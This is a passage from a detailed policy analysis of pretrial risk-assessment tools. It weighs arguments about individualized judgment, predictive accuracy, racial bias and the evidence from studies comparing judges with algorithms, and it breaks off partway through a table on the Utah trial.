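Human Rights Watch objects to jailing people "because others like them have committed misconduct". Its argument goes roughly like this:

1. A court that takes away someone's liberty must judge that person as an individual.
2. A risk score reports how often other people with the same recorded facts missed court or were arrested.
3. So a court that jails someone because of a score has not judged that person as an individual.

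The organization gives examples of what a score leaves out. One widely used tool scores a person who missed court for lack of childcare and came in the next morning the same as a person who left the country to escape prosecution. It also counts a shove and a serious knife attack each as one prior violent conviction.

The second premise is right that the weights come from other people, although the facts being weighted are about the defendant. Dale's own court record accounts for 11 of his 13 points. But judges reason in much the same way. A judge who takes last year's missed court date as a bad sign is relying on a belief, learned from other defendants, about how people who miss court tend to behave.

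Judges in Chicago have jailed people on generalizations of this kind. Segal, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Changing Landscapes*, collected reports from volunteers who watched detention hearings there in spring 2025. In several cases, according to the volunteers, a judge ruled that defendants who had allegedly carried a gun illegally would not obey conditions of release, and so had to stay in jail. This was a claim about gun carriers in general, with no failure rate attached. (The report comes from a network that campaigned for the end of cash bail in Illinois, and the volunteers were not lawyers for the most part.)

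Philosophers have argued for decades about whether statistics can justify a verdict against an individual. A famous example comes from L. Jonathan Cohen's *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A thousand people are watching a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid. If the organizers sue a spectator at random, there is a 50.1 percent chance that this person sneaked in. Civil courts normally ask only whether a claim is more likely true than not, yet most people think it would be wrong to make the spectator pay. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) that the case lacks evidence with a suitable causal connection to what this spectator did. Testimony from a witness who saw him climb the fence would be such evidence.

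The rodeo example supports the suspicion that scores are the wrong kind of evidence, but it concerns a past act, climbing a fence, that may have left traces. A court date that Dale misses next month cannot have left any, so a judge has no more evidence of that kind than a formula does. At best, a court can have evidence of what might cause him to miss it. A plane ticket or a threat is good evidence of this sort, and a history of ignoring court dates is fairly good. Being 21 is weaker evidence, closer to having a seat at the rodeo. The objection therefore applies more strongly to some of a tool's inputs than to others.

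Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues instead, in *"We Are All Different"* (2011), that treating people as individuals means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, whether or not it is statistical. Suppose Dale lost his warehouse job, which would raise his score from 13 to 14. A rule that jailed him at 14 points without letting him mention that he had found another job would fail this test, while a judge who read the score and then listened to him would pass. The hearing officers in Harris County, who often told people not to speak, failed the test without any algorithm.

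Benjamin Eidelson, in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), adds that treating people as individuals means giving weight to how they have used their freedom to shape their own lives. Age, one of the PSA's inputs, fits this standard poorly because nobody chooses it. But people also use age against defendants. A court-watcher in Chicago heard a prosecutor justify a more serious charge by saying that the accused was a 19-year-old who had a gun at 9:15 at night.

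The makers of a formula choose its inputs before anyone has met the defendant, so a fact they left out cannot change the score, whereas a judge can take it into account. Robinson and Koepke warn that people in court can easily mistake a statistic about a group for a diagnosis of the person in front of them. Both are good reasons not to let a score decide whether someone goes to jail, but much weaker reasons to keep it from a judge who understands what it means and has time to hear the facts it leaves out.

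Human Rights Watch disagrees, arguing that a decision is less legitimate to the extent that a score influenced it, even if the judge also considered other facts. That standard would be hard to apply consistently, because judges who rely on experience are also drawing on other people's cases. The Pretrial Justice Institute partly concedes this, writing that judges who weigh the same facts by instinct will reproduce the tools' effects "in a less transparent manner".

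Opponents and supporters of the tools mostly agree that no one should be detained on a score alone. Robinson and Koepke quote Arnold Ventures, the PSA's funder, as saying a risk assessment should not be the basis for detaining anyone. The R Street Institute's *10 Practical Ways to Improve State Bail Systems*, published in October 2026, urges states to require a tool but says it should never be the sole basis for detention. Slobogin, who supports a presumption in favor of the score, is in a small minority.

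### The appearance of science

The remaining argument is about how tools affect courts. Its first premise is that a number from a formula makes a decision to jail someone look objective, and therefore harder to challenge. The Pretrial Justice Institute calls this "a veneer of scientific objectivity". The second premise is that reformers have limited money, time and political support, and whatever goes into building and running tools can't go to changes that would free more people. If both premises are true, places that adopt tools will jail more people than they would have after other reforms, so they should refuse even an accurate tool.

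Officials who want fewer releases can move the cut-offs while the process still looks scientific. Human Rights Watch reports that judges in San Francisco moved several categories of people into higher risk classes. It also reports that in Lucas County, Ohio, the detention rate rose after the county adopted the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), and the share of people who pleaded guilty at their first appearance doubled.

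New Jersey's jails held far fewer people before trial after the state began using the PSA, but the state also required police to release many people with a citation, a written order to come to court, instead of taking them into custody. Courts usually adopt a tool along with other changes, as Robinson and Koepke acknowledge, so it is hard to tell whether the tool caused a good or bad result. They cite a 2019 review by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues, which found only weak evidence that tools reduce incarceration.

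The argument does not fit Chicago's courts well. In the hearings that volunteers watched, judges jailed or electronically monitored most of the people with low scores, so they were hardly using the scores to make those decisions look scientific. Illinois also abolished cash bail while Cook County went on using the PSA, so a tool need not crowd out a larger reform. The argument may be right about particular counties, where local people can judge what else their officials would have done, but it is too speculative to support a general ban.

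Human Rights Watch also makes the broader complaint that tools help courts process cases efficiently and so let the country go on arresting too many people. This could be true, but the same objection would apply to almost anything that made courts work better, and refusing to improve courts would harm people who are in jail now.

### If the tool can only release people

Kentucky's program of release without a judge and the civil rights coalition's fallback rules use risk-assessment tools only to release people. The argument from innocence is much weaker there, because the score does not put anyone in jail. A person whose score does not qualify them for release waits for a judge, as everyone did before.

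The argument about individual treatment also becomes weaker, though Dale still has a complaint. His PSA scores add up to 9, too high for automatic release in Kentucky. Someone else arrested for shoplifting might go home within hours because people with similar records did well in the past. Dale could reasonably feel that he is waiting in jail because of what strangers did. But missing out on automatic release is less serious than losing his liberty because of the score.

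His complaint would apply equally to a rule that released everyone charged with certain offenses, since that also sorts people by class. Human Rights Watch and the civil rights coalition's allies favor such rules, so they seem to object mainly to *jailing* people by class.

One-way use can also leak information to judges. A Kentucky judge who gets a call about an ordinary shoplifting case may infer that the defendant failed one of the tests. The coalition would let courts withhold unfavorable scores from judges, but judges would still know that the person was not released automatically. If they respond by setting harsher terms, some people will again be in jail partly because of a score.

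The worry about diverted effort is as strong as before, because a court that uses a tool to quickly release people in the easiest cases may feel less pressure to give everyone else a proper hearing. Only the objection that the tool makes detention look scientific is weaker, since a tool used this way produces no official finding that a person should be held.

### What would replace the tools

If a court drops its tool and changes nothing else, it returns to unaided discretion, often with cash bail. None of the organizations that reject the tools wants that. They propose releasing people based on the charge, holding better hearings for the rest, and giving people practical help getting to court.

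Robinson and Koepke suggest, for example, that everyone accused of a misdemeanor could go free automatically. Connecticut tried a cautious version in 2017, ending cash bail for misdemeanors except in domestic violence cases and where a judge found a significant risk of flight, danger or interference with the case. Whiting (2026), in *9 years after bail reform, pretrial detention rates remain the same*, reports figures from the Vera Institute of Justice, a research and reform organization, showing that the state held just under 4,000 people before trial in an average month of 2016, about 3,600 in 2019 and 3,500 in June 2026.

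This is a drop of roughly an eighth in ten years, and the law may not have caused all of it. Massachusetts cut its pretrial population by 16 percent between 2019 and 2025. A Vera researcher blames high bail for Connecticut's limited progress. The median amount there is $50,000, against about $5,000 in the other states Vera studied. A rule about misdemeanors also doesn't help people charged with felonies. Class D felonies, a lower-level class that includes second-degree assault, accounted for 21 percent of the people held.

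Virginia repealed laws that presumed people facing certain more serious charges should not get bail. Shang (2024), in *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?*, summarizes the state sentencing commission's findings that more people went free after the repeal, with minimal effects on missed court dates and new arrests. Kentucky's automatic release program, which relied more on its list of charges than on scores, provides similar evidence.

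R Street, by contrast, wants states to replace offense-based bail schedules with individual review informed by a tool. Bail schedules and release lists both sort people by charge, but only a schedule can keep a person in jail because they can't afford bail.

Court-date reminders are the cheapest alternative, and the Pretrial Justice Institute considers them the only pretrial practice that research has consistently found to improve appearance in court. Robinson and Koepke cite studies in which reminders cut missed court dates by as much as a third. In the earlier example, eight of the 20 people in a high-risk band missed court. A cut of a third would lower that to about five, and the band's failure rate from 40 percent to about 27 percent. A tool built on records from before the reminders would still predict 40 percent. However, reminders don't address the risk of violence, and someone still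 has to decide whom to release.

### Detention hearings in Illinois

Illinois offers the best test of a demanding hearing. Since September 2023, a judge there can order detention at the outset only if the charge is on a list and the prosecutor files a petition. As Segal and colleagues explain, the prosecutor must then prove three things by clear and convincing evidence:

- The proof is evident, or the presumption great, that the person committed the offense.
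- The person poses a real and present threat to someone's safety, or is likely to flee deliberately. An isolated missed court date does not count as flight.
- No conditions of release could reduce the risk enough.

The law does not ban risk scores, and judges in Cook County still receive them. Illinois can therefore show the effects of a stricter standard for detention, but not of abandoning risk scores.

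The early results were encouraging. In the first three months, jail bookings and populations fell more than past trends would have predicted, according to the Loyola University Chicago Center for Criminal Justice. Olson, Stemen and colleagues (2025) report in *Pretrial Detention and Supervision Under the PFA* that average jail populations fell over the first year by 14 percent in Cook and other urban counties and by 25 percent in rural ones. Hancock (2024) reported no change in the rate of missed court dates in *A year after end of cash bail, early research shows impact less*.

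Then jail populations rose again. By July 2025 the state still held fewer people before trial than it had under cash bail, but Cook, Lake and Kane counties held more. The total number of people in jail or under supervision had grown by 17 percent in two years. Olson and colleagues think that much of the growth in supervision has little to do with the law, because judges began using a new state agency that in 2023 started to offer supervision in counties that had never had it.

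The rebound in Cook County is more troubling for advocates of hearings. Robinson and Koepke expected demanding hearings to discourage detention, partly because they require time and effort from officials. But the county's chief prosecutor, Eileen O'Neill Burke, has required her staff to seek detention for certain gun charges. Judges granted 69 percent of detention requests in felony cases, excluding domestic violence, between the law's start and February 2026. Her office told WTTW News that prosecutors evaluate the evidence in every case and seek detention for dangerous people.

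Her policy cannot be the whole explanation, because the Loyola researchers had already seen jail populations in the state level off or rise during the law's first year, before she took office in December 2024. They suggest that violations may also contribute. A judge can jail someone for up to 30 days for missing a required hearing, and can revoke a person's release on a much weaker showing than the law requires for initial detention.

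Hearings may also get worse as the novelty wears off. In fall 2023, volunteers from the same network that watched court in 2025 mostly praised what they saw, describing judges who asked questions and defense lawyers who contested the prosecutor's account. By 2025, some thought that detention had become the default and that the defense had to argue for release. The two rounds are not strictly comparable, because the earlier volunteers also watched hearings where detention was not a possible outcome.

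The law's effect on crime is disputed. The Coalition to End Money Bond's *It's Been Three Years Since the Pretrial Fairness Act Went Into Effect* (2026) reports that 94 percent of the more than 177,000 people released in Cook County have not been charged with a new offense against a person. That figure leaves out new property, drug and gun charges, and it is not compared with the years before the law. Tabor and Kapoor's *Three things to know three years later about the end of cash* (2026), written for a think tank critical of the law, finds an increase in new charges in the county's data. The law requires two state bodies to collect and publish figures that could help settle the dispute, but they have not done so, and two organizations are suing to make them.

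## Are the tools too inaccurate or too biased to use, compared with unaided judges?

A person may accept statistical prediction in principle and still think these tools' predictions are too inaccurate, or too unfair to Black defendants, for a court to use. Evidence supports both complaints, but they justify dropping a tool only if judges do better without it or if the court can avoid predicting at all.

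### How well the tools rank people

In *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021) reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial tools, including the PSA. The AUCs ran from 0.64 to 0.73, meaning the tools rated a person who failed as riskier than one who didn't between 64 and 73 times in 100.

Researchers disagree about how to label these AUCs. By the convention that the R Street Institute cites, an AUC between 0.64 and 0.70 is "good" and anything higher is "excellent". Severson and colleagues use nearly the same boundaries but call the 0.64 to 0.70 range "fair". *Making Sense of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, a critical article for defense lawyers in The Champion, wrongly infers from the AUCs that even the best tools err 30 to 40 percent of the time. The AUC does not directly measure how many predictions are wrong. The tool in the earlier example had an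 AUC of 0.68 and was right about 80 out of 100 people.

The New Mexico data give a better idea of what such numbers mean in a courtroom. The PSA's failure-to-appear score had an AUC of 0.713 there, near the top of the range. The share of people who came to court fell at every step of the scale:

| Failure-to-appear score | Came to court |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% |
| 2 | 83.2% |
| 3 | 72.8% |
| 4 | 63.3% |
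| 5 | 50.0% |
| 6 | 48.5% |

The score identifies a group of people who nearly always come to court, but even among people with the highest scores, only roughly half stay away. A tool like this is much better suited to deciding whom to release quickly than whom to jail.

Better software might not help much. *AI in Pre-Trial Risk Assessment* (2020) argued that the main obstacle is that whether someone misses court or gets arrested depends heavily on chance. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that machine learning has had mixed results against older methods on crime data, though it gains most from rich material such as text and audio, which these comparisons mostly lacked. A current AI model that read the police report and listened to the hearing might do better, but it would be much harder for a defendant to challenge.

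### Predicting violence

Judges fear violence most, but the PSA predicts it worst, partly because it is rare. Suppose a court releases 1,000 people, and police will arrest 30 of them for a violent crime before trial. A violence flag that catches half of the 30 and wrongly marks 10 percent of the other 970 would mark 15 people correctly and 97 wrongly.

| | Arrested for violence | Not arrested for violence | Total |
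|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 97 | 112 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 873 | 888 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The flag is right about 15 of the 112 people it marks, or 13 percent. The other 97 are only 10 percent of the 970 people who were not violent, but they are more than three times the number who were. To be right more often than wrong while still catching 15 violent people, the flag could wrongly mark no more than 14 of the 970. Its AUC is nonetheless 0.70, which would count as good under R Street's convention.

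Real flags are similar or worse. In New Mexico, 12.7 percent of flagged people had a new violent arrest or charge, compared with 4.7 percent of unflagged people. Because the flag marked only about one person in eight, it missed more than 70 percent of those who went on to have one. Its AUC was 0.584. In Cook County the gap was even smaller. The director of a Chicago bail fund, quoted in The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray*, put violent rearrests at 1 percent of flagged people and half of 1 percent of the rest. (Judges may have jailed the most dangerous of the flagged people, which would make the flag look weaker than it is.)

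Barabas, Dinakar and Doyle (2019) use this kind of arithmetic to argue against the tools in *The Problem with Risk Assessment Tools*. They note that 92 percent of the people whom the PSA flags for violence will not be arrested for a violent crime. A tool designed only to be as accurate as possible would predict that nobody will be violent. In the invented example, that prediction would be correct for 970 people, while the flag is correct for only 888. Barabas and her coauthors also object that the flag doesn't show judges the underlying percentage. A judge who sees that a defendant is "at risk" of violence may assume the chance is much higher than 8 percent, and judges are already nervous. One told them, "You don't want to be the judge that releases someone" who then does something horrible.

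They are right that the flag is no basis for believing that a particular person will be violent. But accuracy is a poor measure, as the earlier example of missed court dates showed, especially when the outcome is rare. In the invented example, a flagged person is about eight times as likely as an unflagged one to be arrested for violence. In New Mexico, flagged people were nearly three times as likely. The flag is therefore informative, even though most flagged people do nothing violent.

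The three also signed a longer statement with 15 other researchers, *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns* (2019), which goes further and claims that tools cannot distinguish one person's risk of violence from another's at all, because the uncertainty about any individual is so wide (20 to 60 percent, for instance) that everyone's range overlaps. In New Mexico, though, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 10.9 to 14.4 percent for the flagged group and from 4.3 to 5.1 percent for the unflagged group. The two groups clearly differ, although nobody can tell which members of the flagged group will be violent.

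Desmarais and colleagues reply that pretrial tools predict violence much better than chance, and about as well as risk tools do elsewhere in criminal justice. They say the tools should be compared with unaided human judgment, not with perfection. The two sides are largely answering different questions. A flagged person is more likely to be violent than other people, as Desmarais and her coauthors argue, but is still unlikely to be violent, which is the concern of Barabas and her coauthors.

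How a court may act on that "yes" depends on how it weighs the harms. Jailing all 112 flagged people would prevent 15 violent arrests, or one for every seven and a half people jailed. By the earlier standard, this is worth doing only if the violence behind one arrest is more than seven and a half times as bad as one jail stay. Some people would judge a shooting to be that bad, but few would say the same of a shove, and the PSA's flag does not distinguish between them.

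The same arithmetic applies to judges. If only 30 people in 1,000 will be violent, a judge who jails people as dangerous will mostly jail people who would not have been violent, unless the judge is extraordinarily good at telling them apart. A judge probably can't do that from the charge and the criminal record, which the flag already uses, but might be able to with evidence such as an explicit threat to a witness.

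Desmarais and her coauthors also point out that we know how rare pretrial violence is largely because of studies of the tools. Typically, fewer than 1 to 3 percent of released people are rearrested for a violent crime. That finding should appeal to opponents of the tools, and a defense lawyer can cite it to a frightened judge. Courts could also replace the flag with a percentage. Severson and colleagues recommend giving judges more information about uncertainty, especially about violence, and "13 in 100 people like this" is harder to misread than a warning label.

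### What an arrest measures

The figures so far count arrests, which are only a proxy for crimes. Police make an arrest in fewer than half of reported violent crimes and fewer than a quarter of reported property crimes, according to the researchers' statement.

These gaps matter more because they do not affect everyone equally. The statement cites a study in which Black people were 83 percent more likely than white people to be arrested for marijuana at age 22, and 235 percent more likely at 27, although the two groups used it at similar rates. It also reports that police were three times as likely to search Black drivers as white drivers during traffic stops, although searches of drivers of color found contraband less often.

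This difference can affect both a tool's scores and the test of their accuracy. Heavier policing gives a Black defendant more prior convictions and pending charges, which raise the score. It also makes a new arrest more likely after release, so the score looks correct when researchers check it against new arrests.

How serious the problem is depends on what the tool predicts. Whether someone came to court does not depend on where police patrol, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi trust studies of missed court dates more than studies of rearrest. Violent crimes usually have a victim who can report them, so arrests for violence are a better measure of crime than arrests for drug possession. Scores that predict any new arrest are the most vulnerable to the problem. Colorado's tool was broader still, counting any new criminal filing, even one from a traffic stop, as a risk to "public safety".

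In New Mexico, the PSA also predicted missed court dates better than other outcomes. A court that took this objection seriously could keep the failure-to-appear score and drop the new-arrest score. This would not fully solve the problem, because a pending charge and a prior conviction add points to both scores.

### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known accusation of racial bias concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool from a company then called Northpointe. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica compared COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, with whether the defendants reoffended over the next two years. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely to have been labeled low risk.

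Northpointe and other critics of the analysis replied that this was the wrong test. They argued that a score should mean the same thing for everyone, so that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffend at the same rate. Researchers call this predictive parity, and the makers of risk tools normally test for it.

An example shows how both sides could be right about the numbers. Two groups each have 1,000 released people, with rearrest rates of 40 percent in Group A and 20 percent in Group B. In both groups, 60 percent of the people a tool flags are rearrested, and the tool flags 60 percent of the people who are rearrested.

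| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 400 | 200 |
| Flagged and rearrested | 240 | 120 |
| Flagged in total | 400 | 200 |
| Flagged but not rearrested | 160 | 80 |
| Not rearrested in total | 600 | 800 |
| **False positive rate** | **26.7%** | **10.0%** |

A flag means the same in both groups, yet someone in Group A who would have stayed out of trouble is more than twice as likely to get one. Nobody designed the tool to do this. The false positive rate follows from the other three numbers:

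false positive rate = *r* / (1 − *r*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × *c*

Here *r* is the group's rearrest rate, *v* is the share of flagged people who are rearrested, and *c* is the share of rearrested people whom the tool flagged. If two groups have the same *v* and *c* but different *r*, their false positive rates must also differ, unless the tool makes no mistakes. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2017, and it also applies to a judge who sorts people into "dangerous" and "safe".

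A court could equalize the false positive rates by setting a higher cut-off for Group A. But then two people with the same risk would get different labels because of their group, and people flagged in Group A would be more likely to be rearrested than people flagged in Group B.

The choice between these measures is a moral one. The Champion argues that pretrial law should treat jailing someone needlessly as a worse mistake than releasing someone who fails, and that defenders of predictive parity have never reconciled their measure with that priority. This is a good argument about detention. If the court jails everyone flagged, it needlessly jails 160 people in Group A and 80 in Group B, even though the tool is calibrated. But the harm comes from jailing flagged people, so the difference in false positive rates is much less serious if a flag only means a wait for a hearing or an extra text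 message.

The formula also takes the rearrest rates as given. If police watch Group A more closely, some of the difference between 40 and 20 percent reflects policing rather than crime. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) make this argument in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, a new analysis of the Florida data. Using methods meant to separate cause from correlation, they conclude that the data contain racial bias and that common statistical models, including the kind behind COMPAS, make it worse. They also dispute the usual claim that correcting for bias must make predictions less accurate. If accuracy is measured against biased arrest records, a correction that appears to lower it may bring the predictions closer to actual crime. This argument is logically sound but hard to confirm because, as they acknowledge, reliable data exist only on who is arrested, not on who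 commits crimes.

Evidence about other pretrial tools is less alarming, though it has gaps. The 2021 review found that the tools mostly ranked people about equally well across races, but did notably worse for defendants of color in three comparisons. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi caution that the studies rarely reported false positive rates, which might have looked worse. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*, by Severson and Ferguson, examined 22,387 felony cases in New Mexico's largest county. The PSA's two main scores performed similarly across racial groups, but its violence flag performed poorly for Black defendants. In the later study of two other New Mexico districts, race was missing from 65 percent of records, so the researchers could not compare the tool's performance across racial groups.

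### Would dropping the tool remove the bias?

In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), Sandra Mayson argues that all prediction uses the past to guess the future, so if the past was racially unequal, any method of prediction will project that inequality forward. A judge who sees three prior convictions and sets high bail is using the same tainted record as the PSA, and would still have that record if the score were taken away. Desmarais and colleagues agree, and add that a formula at least shows how much weight each fact gets.

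Mayson's reply refutes the idea that a court can eliminate racial bias by dropping its tool, but it does not show that judges and tools are equally biased. A judge can, in theory, give little weight to a marijuana conviction from a heavily policed neighborhood, whereas the PSA counts it like any other misdemeanor conviction. A judge can also add prejudices that the tool lacks. Which happens more often is an empirical question. Mayson would rather change how courts respond to risk, using help instead of restraint where possible, which would make errors by either judges or tools less harmful.

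### How well do judges predict?

Judges' accuracy is difficult to measure because judges don't write down forecasts. They only release people or jail them, and they may do so for reasons other than risk.

One way to compare people with risk tools is to ask people for forecasts in an experiment. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid recruited 400 people online and showed each 50 short descriptions of real defendants from the COMPAS data. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports that their guesses about who would reoffend within two years were 62 percent accurate on average, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS. The result embarrassed the makers of risk tools, but it is weak evidence about judges. The participants learned after each guess whether they had been right, which judges seldom do, and people did considerably worse in studies without that feedback. They also saw only a few relevant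 facts, while a judge has to pick those out from a police report, a prosecutor's argument and the defendant's manner.

Research on real decisions raises doubts about how much of that information judges use. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an experiment in which a simple two-factor rule best described how three-quarters of the participating judges decided bail. In an older study, judges said they considered many factors but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation.

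Researchers who compare judges with an algorithm on real cases face the selective labels problem, which is that they can't see how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Suppose two 30-year-olds have identical records. One is calm in court, and the judge releases him. The other threatens his ex-wife in front of the judge, who jails him. The first man comes back to court and stays out of trouble. A researcher who has only the records might assume that the second would have done the same and conclude that the judge was wrong to jail him. If judges notice real warning signs that the data leave out, the people they jail are riskier than released people with the same records, and an algorithm that would free them looks better than it is.

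Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, found a partial solution in bail cases from New York City. Cases there went to judges more or less at random, and some judges were much more lenient than others. Here is the idea with invented numbers:

1. Lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and 15 of the 90 miss court. Strict judges release 80 of every 100, and 12 of the 80 miss court. Because of the random assignment, both sets of judges see similar people.
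2. Start with the 90 whom the lenient judges released. Let the algorithm jail the ten it considers riskiest, so that 80 stay free, as under the strict judges.
3. Count how many of those ten really did miss court. If it was six, nine failures remain among the 80 who are free, against 12 under the strict judges.

The algorithm outperformed the strict judges at the same jailing rate, in a comparison that used only people whose conduct the researchers could observe. This was possible because the algorithm only chose additional people to jail from among those judges had released. To simulate a policy that would also free people whom every judge jailed, Kleinberg and colleagues had to make assumptions about what those people would have done, and they tried several.

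In the simulation, the algorithm could cut crime, which in this study mainly meant missed court dates, by up to 24.7 percent with the same number of people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. It could do this while also reducing racial disparities in who was jailed.

The judges released people with a 75 percent predicted risk almost as often as people with a 48 percent risk. The additional people jailed by stricter judges came from all levels of risk, instead of mainly from the highest. Judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release risky people whose latest charge was minor, and to treat safe people as risky when the charge was serious. This habit would lead a judge to underrate the risk of a defendant like Dale, who is charged with shoplifting but has a pending drug case and recently missed a court date.

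These results are good evidence that New York's judges could have ranked defendants better, but much weaker evidence for the tools that courts use. The algorithm was a machine learning model that combined many decision trees, and no court had deployed it. The PSA, by contrast, adds up a few whole numbers. In comparisons with judges who already have a tool, the tools do not always outperform the judges. The algorithm's gains also depend on judges following it every time, which no American court requires.

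The economist Ashesh Rambachan (2024) took a more cautious approach to the same data. A judge who frees a high-risk defendant may not have made a mistake, because the judge may know something that is not in the records or care more about the harm of jail. Rambachan therefore looked for judges whose decisions could not be explained by any combination of reasonable preferences and private information. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, he estimated that at least 20 percent of the judges made systematic errors in predicting misconduct. The other judges may have made such errors too. He also found that using an algorithm only in the kinds of cases where judges made these errors gave better results than leaving every decision to the judges. Whether replacing judges in all cases was better depended on how one weighed jail against misconduct.

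### Judges with rules of their own

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions, without data on which defendants later failed. Releasing people based on its predictions would have led to less crime than the judges' actual decisions did, presumably because the model imitated the judges consistently, without whatever had swayed them from one case to the next.

Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, looked for such patterns in the decisions of 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. Since a court settlement in 2019, the county has automatically released most people accused of misdemeanors, and magistrates hold bail hearings in the more serious cases. In each of the about 22,000 hearings in the data, the magistrate either granted a personal bond, which requires no money up front, or set cash bail.

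For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a short series of yes-or-no questions about matters such as age, pending cases and past warrants could reproduce at least 85 percent of decisions. This figure overstates how mechanical the magistrates were, because Manchanda and colleagues had first removed the roughly 18 percent of cases that none of their best simple rules could predict. Magistrates also refused a personal bond in 82.5 percent of the original cases, so always guessing "refuse" would often have been right. Still, for some magistrates the rules predicted both refusals and grants well.

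The magistrates followed different rules. When Manchanda and colleagues matched similar cases, the same magistrate decided both the same way about 76 percent of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55 percent of the time. One pair disagreed in 94 percent of cases with defendants aged 24 or younger. For 12 of the 21 magistrates, whether the defendant was Black was among the 15 best predictors of the decision. This isn't proof of discrimination, since race may be correlated with factors missing from the data, but a tool with the same record would face serious objections.

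The study has no data on what defendants did after release, so it cannot show whether the magistrates' rules were any good. But it weakens the contrast between a formula that treats people as members of a class and a judge who considers each person individually. The magistrates in effect assessed many of these defendants with a formula that no one had published or tested, and the formula depended on who was on duty.

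The cases that the researchers removed support the judges. The researchers read the files for 100 of them and found that some were clerical errors, while in others the magistrate had information that was missing from the database. Of two men facing the same charge of assaulting a family member, one had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle and got a personal bond, while the other had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their baby, and did not get one. Another defendant had missed a court date, but he explained that he had been in custody elsewhere that day, and the magistrate released him without bail. The PSA would have given him points for the missed date unless someone had corrected the record.

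## What happens when judges are given a score?

American judges are free to ignore a risk score, so a court that adopts a tool as an aid is counting on judges to change some decisions because of it, and to change the right ones. Researchers have tested whether judges do this by running randomized trials, studying changes in state law, and interviewing judges.

### The Dane County trial

The first randomized trial of the PSA took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 1,891 first-arrest cases from it. At a hearing soon after the arrest, a judge chose between cash bail and release on recognizance, which the county calls a "signature bond". In a random half of the cases, the judge received the PSA's scores and a recommendation for one or the other. In the other half, the same judge decided without them,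 but the researchers still worked out what the recommendation would have been.

When the judge did not see the tool's recommendation, the judge's decision matched it in just under 70 percent of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, so most of the agreement was not due to the tool's influence. When the two differed, the recommendation was usually harsher than the judge's decision.

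The extra agreement did not make the judge's decisions noticeably better. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of error: releasing someone on a signature bond who was then arrested for a new crime, and setting cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested if released on a signature bond. Neither kind, nor the total, changed significantly when the judge saw the PSA. The same was true for white and non-white defendants and for men and women.

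### How the trial gets around selective labels

Because of the selective labels problem, researchers normally cannot count a judge's unnecessary bail decisions. They still cannot count them in a randomized study, but randomization makes the number of people who would stay out of trouble if released about the same in both groups, so this unknown number cancels out when researchers compare the groups.

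Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group, and call *N* the number in each who would stay out of trouble if released on a signature bond. These figures are invented:

| | PSA shown | PSA withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a signature bond | 700 | 720 |
| Released, then arrested | 140 | 150 |
| Released, not arrested | 560 | 570 |
| Given cash bail unnecessarily | *N* − 560 | *N* − 570 |

Showing the judge the PSA prevented 10 mistaken releases. It also added 10 unnecessary bail decisions, because (*N* − 560) − (*N* − 570) = 10 whatever *N* is. In this example, the researchers can tell that the judge made the same number of errors with the tool as without it, even though they don't know what that number is.

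The method works only if the PSA affects defendants solely through the judge's decision. In the trial, defendants did not know whether the judge had seen a score. If a judge told a defendant that the PSA had rated him high risk, and this changed his behavior after release, the comparison would be invalid.

The method also assumes that seeing the PSA in one case does not affect the judge's decisions in later cases. A judge who sees the tool's output in half of all cases might pick up its way of assessing risk and use it in the other half. The study would then underestimate the tool's influence. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests partly to reduce this problem, and they cite evidence that it was not serious.

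### What the null result means

One reason for the lack of improvement is that the judge changed few decisions. Suppose the 5.6 points came from 56 changed decisions in every 1,000 cases, and the tool was right in three-quarters of them. The judge would have corrected 42 errors and made 14 new ones, lowering the error rate by 2.8 percentage points. A trial of this size could easily miss an improvement that small.

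The tool's recommendations were also not especially good. The same data suggest that always following them would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed. If so, the judge had little to gain from agreeing with the tool more often.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for the best rule for when to show the judge the PSA. They found it was best to show it only when it raised the violence flag and gave fairly high scores for both missed court and new arrests, which would cover a small minority of cases. Even this rule would have cut the error rate by only about one percentage point compared with never showing the PSA.

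These interim results cover about 40 percent of the cases enrolled in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method rather than as final findings. The results also concern cash bail, which differs from jail. Some people pay bail and go home, while others stay in jail despite a signature bond, for example because immigration authorities have asked the jail to hold them.

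### The Utah trial

The Utah trial is much larger. Imai and colleagues have data on 9,855 cases and analyze only each person's first arrest during the study. They assigned defendants to groups at random, so a judge either always or never saw the PSA for a given person. The trial left out an unknown number of people whose out-of-state records Utah's software could not read.

Because Utah's judges decided without a hearing, they could not be swayed by a defendant's manner or a lawyer's argument. They were also much harsher than the tool, the reverse of the pattern in Dane County:

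| | PSA withheld | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| PSA favored release, judge released | 13.3% | 18.0% |
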